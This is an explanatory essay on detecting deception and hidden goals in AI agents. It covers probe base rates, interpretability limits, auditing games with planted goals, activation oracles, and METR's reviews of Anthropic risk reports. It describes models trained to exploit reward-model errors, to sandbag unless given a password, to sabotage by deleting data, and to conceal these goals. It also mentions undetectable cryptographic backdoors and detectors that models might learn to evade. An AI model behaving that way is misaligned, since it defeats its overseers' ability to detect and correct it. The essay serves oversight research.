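Even a very good probe would mostly raise false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 action in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million actions, the owner would see:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deceptive actions | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 honest actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

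Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. For half of the alarms to be correct, the probe would have to flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest actions. Counting the total number of alarms would not help much, because the deceptive actions raise the overall alarm rate only from 1% to 1.0094%.

A high AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that raise too many false alarms to be usable. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified results. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. At the 1% threshold, about 1 alarm in 530 would be correct in the example above.

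Probes are still useful as a first filter because they take little compute to run. The owner could send every alarm to a slower, more compute-intensive monitor, which would then have to examine only about 1% of actions. If this monitor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 flagged deceptive actions and 100 of the 9,999 flagged honest ones, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms would be right. But if both detectors misclassify fiction as lying, for instance, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

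### When several explanations fit

A probe detects a pattern but doesn't show how the network uses it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by describing the algorithm the network runs and locating its steps in particular neurons. An owner with such a description might see that the agent checks whether the camera is covered and, if it is, reports that all is well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation, using networks so small that they could try every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could calculate this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second"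 and "the second but not the first".

To test such an account, researchers run the network on one input, replace some activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. They also searched in the reverse order, first for a part of the network that could do the whole task alone and then for an interpretation of it. Many parts qualified, and a single part could have several valid interpretations.

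Méloux and colleagues discuss the response that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That seems reasonable for a network with four possible inputs, where anyone can check them all. With a large model, researchers can test an explanation on only a tiny share of inputs, and two explanations that agree on those may disagree about an untested case that matters.

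Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that the swapping test can become meaningless if researchers allow arbitrarily complicated rules for matching activations to the steps of an algorithm. Under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can then match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed the test for a task they could not do. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple rules, but they then have to assume that the network stores information simply.

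Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can hide behaviour in some kinds of model so that no efficient method can find it, even with full access to the weights.

### Is interpretability the only way to catch a capable deceiver?

A common argument for interpretability is that a sufficiently capable deceiver can write and do whatever its overseers want to see, so its behaviour will never reveal the deception. Faking its internal processing seems much harder. If so, only internal evidence can reliably reveal such an agent.

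Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote the paper on evaluating deception detectors, used to accept this argument. In 2025 he argued that it relies on different standards for the two kinds of evidence, because interpretability also has serious flaws, even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Its tools make errors that nobody knows how to remove, and failing to find a mechanism for deception doesn't prove that none exists, since a researcher who understood 99% of a network could still miss a mechanism in the remaining 1%.

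Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural methods to give high confidence about systems far more intelligent than people, although he thinks a breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers, could change this. Until then, he recommends combining imperfect methods. Overseers could read an agent's reasoning, edit it to say that no test is under way, question several copies that can't coordinate their stories, and set traps. Interpretability would add evidence that is less likely to be wrong in the same cases as the other methods.

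The base-rate example supports this view, since the second detector helped only because its errors were independent. The mixed results for probes also support it. Probes outperformed monitors with access only to actions in one set of experiments, but did worse than a monitor that read written reasoning in another.

One reply to Nanda is that experiments may overstate how well behavioural methods work. Researchers train test models to hide one thing, whereas companies put enormous effort into making commercial models sound friendly and trustworthy. A commercial model's words may therefore reveal less than a test model's, which would make its activations relatively more valuable. This is plausible, but training can also affect activations. Cooney and colleagues note that none of their test models had been trained to evade the detectors, and regard such training as an important next step.

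Another reason for optimism is that networks may be easier to read than researchers had thought. The standard view was that a single neuron usually responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret, but re-expressing the activations this way loses some information.

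Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from an autoencoder, and used them to trace how a model produces its output. If this holds for other models, researchers could often skip the autoencoder and the errors it introduces, and trace an agent's computation in the units the network actually uses. Explanations should then take less work to produce and be easier to check by intervention. Researchers would still have to work out what billions of connections between neurons do together, and give each neuron the right label. Labeling could be difficult even if each neuron has a single, clear function. A neuron for "the diamond is on the pedestal" and a neuron for "the owner will think so" would respond to the same cases until somebody tampered with the camera.

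## Audits of models with known hidden goals

Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and use it to check tests, probes and questions against a known answer, which is the closest equivalent to calibrating an instrument. Auditors who don't know the goal try to find it, and the researchers count how often the auditors succeed.

### The first auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a Claude model the objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, to get high scores. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it went on to exploit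 others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to admit to the objective.

Four teams searched for the hidden objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Because they all had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. A team that came across the invented documents in the training data would have been close to the answer without using interpretability, and there are no such documents to find when a model picks up a goal by accident.

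One prompting method is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have replaced them with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another agent, which had interpretability tools as well as chat, did much worse on the auditing game, with a success rate of 13% according to an unofficial summary of the paper.

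### Which tools find planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tools. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned it from documents describing it and two from example conversations. In each pair, one version was then trained more strongly than the other not to confess it.

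The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table gives some of the overall results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Behaviour | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | Behaviour | 58.0% |
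| The model writing the user's messages, with a helper | Behaviour | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's replies, with a helper | Behaviour | 51.6% |
| Activations pushed towards "honesty" | Internal | 22.3% |

Access to model internals did not consistently improve on chat alone. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, the five internal tools raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger secrecy training. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

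The best behavioural tool, having the model continue raw text, led partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. It worked in up to 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour by predicting raw text, but its gains were modest on models trained on conversations.

The internal tools often produced evidence that the agent failed to use. One model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool made the audits worse, because models it was applied to often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it. A more capable agent might learn more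 from the same activations.

Internal tools made a large difference for some behaviours. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with a tool called an activation oracle. Two behavioural tools did slightly better, with 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped the agent detect this. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it repeatedly produced users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

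### Putting questions to activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study to do this. They insert the recorded activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and add a question in plain English, such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle trains on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, classifies texts, or predicts the words that came before or after the activations.

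Researchers tested the oracle on models that gave hints about a secret word but never used the word itself. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. In two of three such tests of secret-keeping, the oracle matched or beat the best behavioural method.

Activation oracles are close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues proposed for eliciting latent knowledge, and they have a similar weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, which would look the same as reading the model's thoughts. Similarly, a reporter that acts as a human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video, rather than what the model knows.

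Karvonen and colleagues tried to exclude this by teaching models facts about invented people and then showing them only a name, so that a correct answer had to come from what the model had learned. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% without the training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles can therefore extract some hidden knowledge, but they would also give an auditor many wrong answers. They are not trained to express doubt and often guess when they have little information.

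### When some of the models are innocent

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, but a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by UK AISI that included harmless models. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

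After up to 160 hours of combined work, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly: they caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. Training on a single correctly answered example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But such training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still got three of the five wrong, the same score they would have had by calling every model a sandbagger.

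Probes for deception flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also reacted to the harmless models' odd behavior, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust the probes. The game was unrealistically hard in one way, because the red team had trained sandbagging directly into the models. The models therefore never had to reason about sandbagging in writing, where a monitor might have caught it.

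Anthropic's auditors did much better on easier cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to avoid detection. They mixed these with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly.

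The auditing agent alone would have exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, and in some transcripts the model had even written that it had a hidden goal. But this evidence disappeared from the overall summaries and average scores because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An owner who relies on an automated audit should therefore read some of the worst transcripts as well as the summary.

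### From planted goals to natural ones

Researchers call models with deliberately planted goals "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Their value depends on how closely a planted goal resembles one that arises by itself, and there are reasons to think a planted goal could be either easier or harder to detect.

Planted goals may be easier to detect than goals that emerge on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of what it represents. A goal that emerges from months of varied training may be spread more widely. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the same behaviour could be easy or hard to detect depending on the training method, even after they controlled for how strongly the model showed it. Mixing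 the behaviour into more realistic training often made it harder to find than adding it at the end, which is the usual method.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models that each showed a planted quirk 71% of the time. One still conversed normally, while the other repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. The logit lens, a tool that translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make most likely, found words related to the quirk more often in the model that conversed normally. Across 19 models, the tool's success correlated with scores on a general knowledge test at 0.76.

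Training a model to follow a hidden rule can also damage the behavioural evidence. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) plants decision rules in models, such as when to buy a car, and tests whether interpretability tools help an auditor predict the models' choices. Wang and colleagues found that one of these models, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain itself. An interpretability tool might look valuable on such a model only because the model had lost the ability to explain its choices.

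A planted goal is also easier to describe than a natural one. The judge in AuditBench compares the auditor's guesses with a one-line description that the researchers wrote beforehand. A natural goal comes with no such description, and several may fit it equally well. A model organism hides its behaviour because researchers trained it to, usually on a fixed set of questions. An agent that understood why it should hide a goal could adapt to new questions, but it might also have to plan, and so leave traces that a model with a trained habit would not.

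Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent has a hidden goal, and an audit that never accuses harmless agents finds nothing. The chance falls to 0.7% if goals that arise naturally are as easy to find as the planted ones in AuditBench's best case (87% found), but only to 3.9% if they are as hard to find as those in its most difficult group (22% found). Nobody knows which case is closer, or whether natural goals fall within that range. Small samples also make the detection rates themselves uncertain. Finding 7 of 10 planted behaviours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even for more behaviours of the same kind.

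Auditing tools do find natural behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody planted. For example, Anthropic's red-teaming agent noticed that Claude 4 models tend to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But such discoveries don't give a success rate, because nobody knows what the agent missed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much a tool helps an agent predict the results of experiments on a model's natural behaviour. Running the experiment supplies the right answer, so nothing has to be planted. This method can calibrate claims about what a model would do if its situation changed, but not claims about its goal. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the gains that tools show on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

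### What would convince other people

An auditor who finds a hidden goal still has to persuade someone to act on it, perhaps by withdrawing a profitable model. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that evidence from inside the model will rarely be enough, and that the case has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. Suppose a well-tested reporter, which reads the model's internals, warns that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can see how, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the people in charge would take expensive measures in response, however strong the theory and experiments behind the reporter. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that fires suspiciously when the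 model gets a fake opportunity to escape.

Greenblatt sees several uses for internal evidence. It can lead auditors to situations where the model does something plainly bad, although they should not search too hard, because enough effort can make any model look misaligned. It can support one interpretation of a bad act over another. Developers who believe it can take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on a particular reading. Decoded reasoning might also convince people if it reliably predicted what the model did next.

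Greenblatt accepts the argument's implication that an AI could carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence that would convince anyone, once those actions are too subtle for people to understand even with help.

The events of 2026 fit this view. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. A worrying probe reading might also have led them to slow down, but no company has yet had to make that decision based on a probe reading alone. To win AISI's sandbagging game, the auditors also had to convince a referee that their case against each sandbagger was clear, and their probe results were hard to explain and hard to trust.

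One reader of Greenblatt's essay replied that interpretability researchers should take it as a challenge to communicate better, until the relevant people understand why a firing probe is alarming. A record of accuracy might matter more than explanation. People evacuate buildings for smoke alarms without knowing how they work, because the alarms have long been reliable. Auditing games could build a similar record for probes and oracles, but results so far are mixed and cover only planted behaviour. Greenblatt's conclusion seems right for now, but it would weaken if internal tools repeatedly detected goals that nobody had planted and that later showed up in behaviour.

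Greenblatt suggested that developers could use a robust enough detector to improve their training. Another reader questioned this because the model might learn to evade the detector. The detector would then also lose its value as evidence.

### What METR could check

Outsiders usually see even less than a company's own auditors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It cites experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and alignment tests. The evidence from adversarially designed training, which is the closest of the four to an auditing game, supports only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment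 confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the report, the company raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from the evidence as the company described it, but could not compare those descriptions with the transcripts or run their own tests to see whether an audit had missed something. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but redacted nothing. METR made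 small changes after the company's feedback and kept its conclusions.

METR had seen more in the spring, when Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and other materials for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6. But even with full access, a reviewer could not simply verify a company's claims. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the models to do well on them.

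Access then improved a great deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's first results concerned a different question, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment of what it meant.
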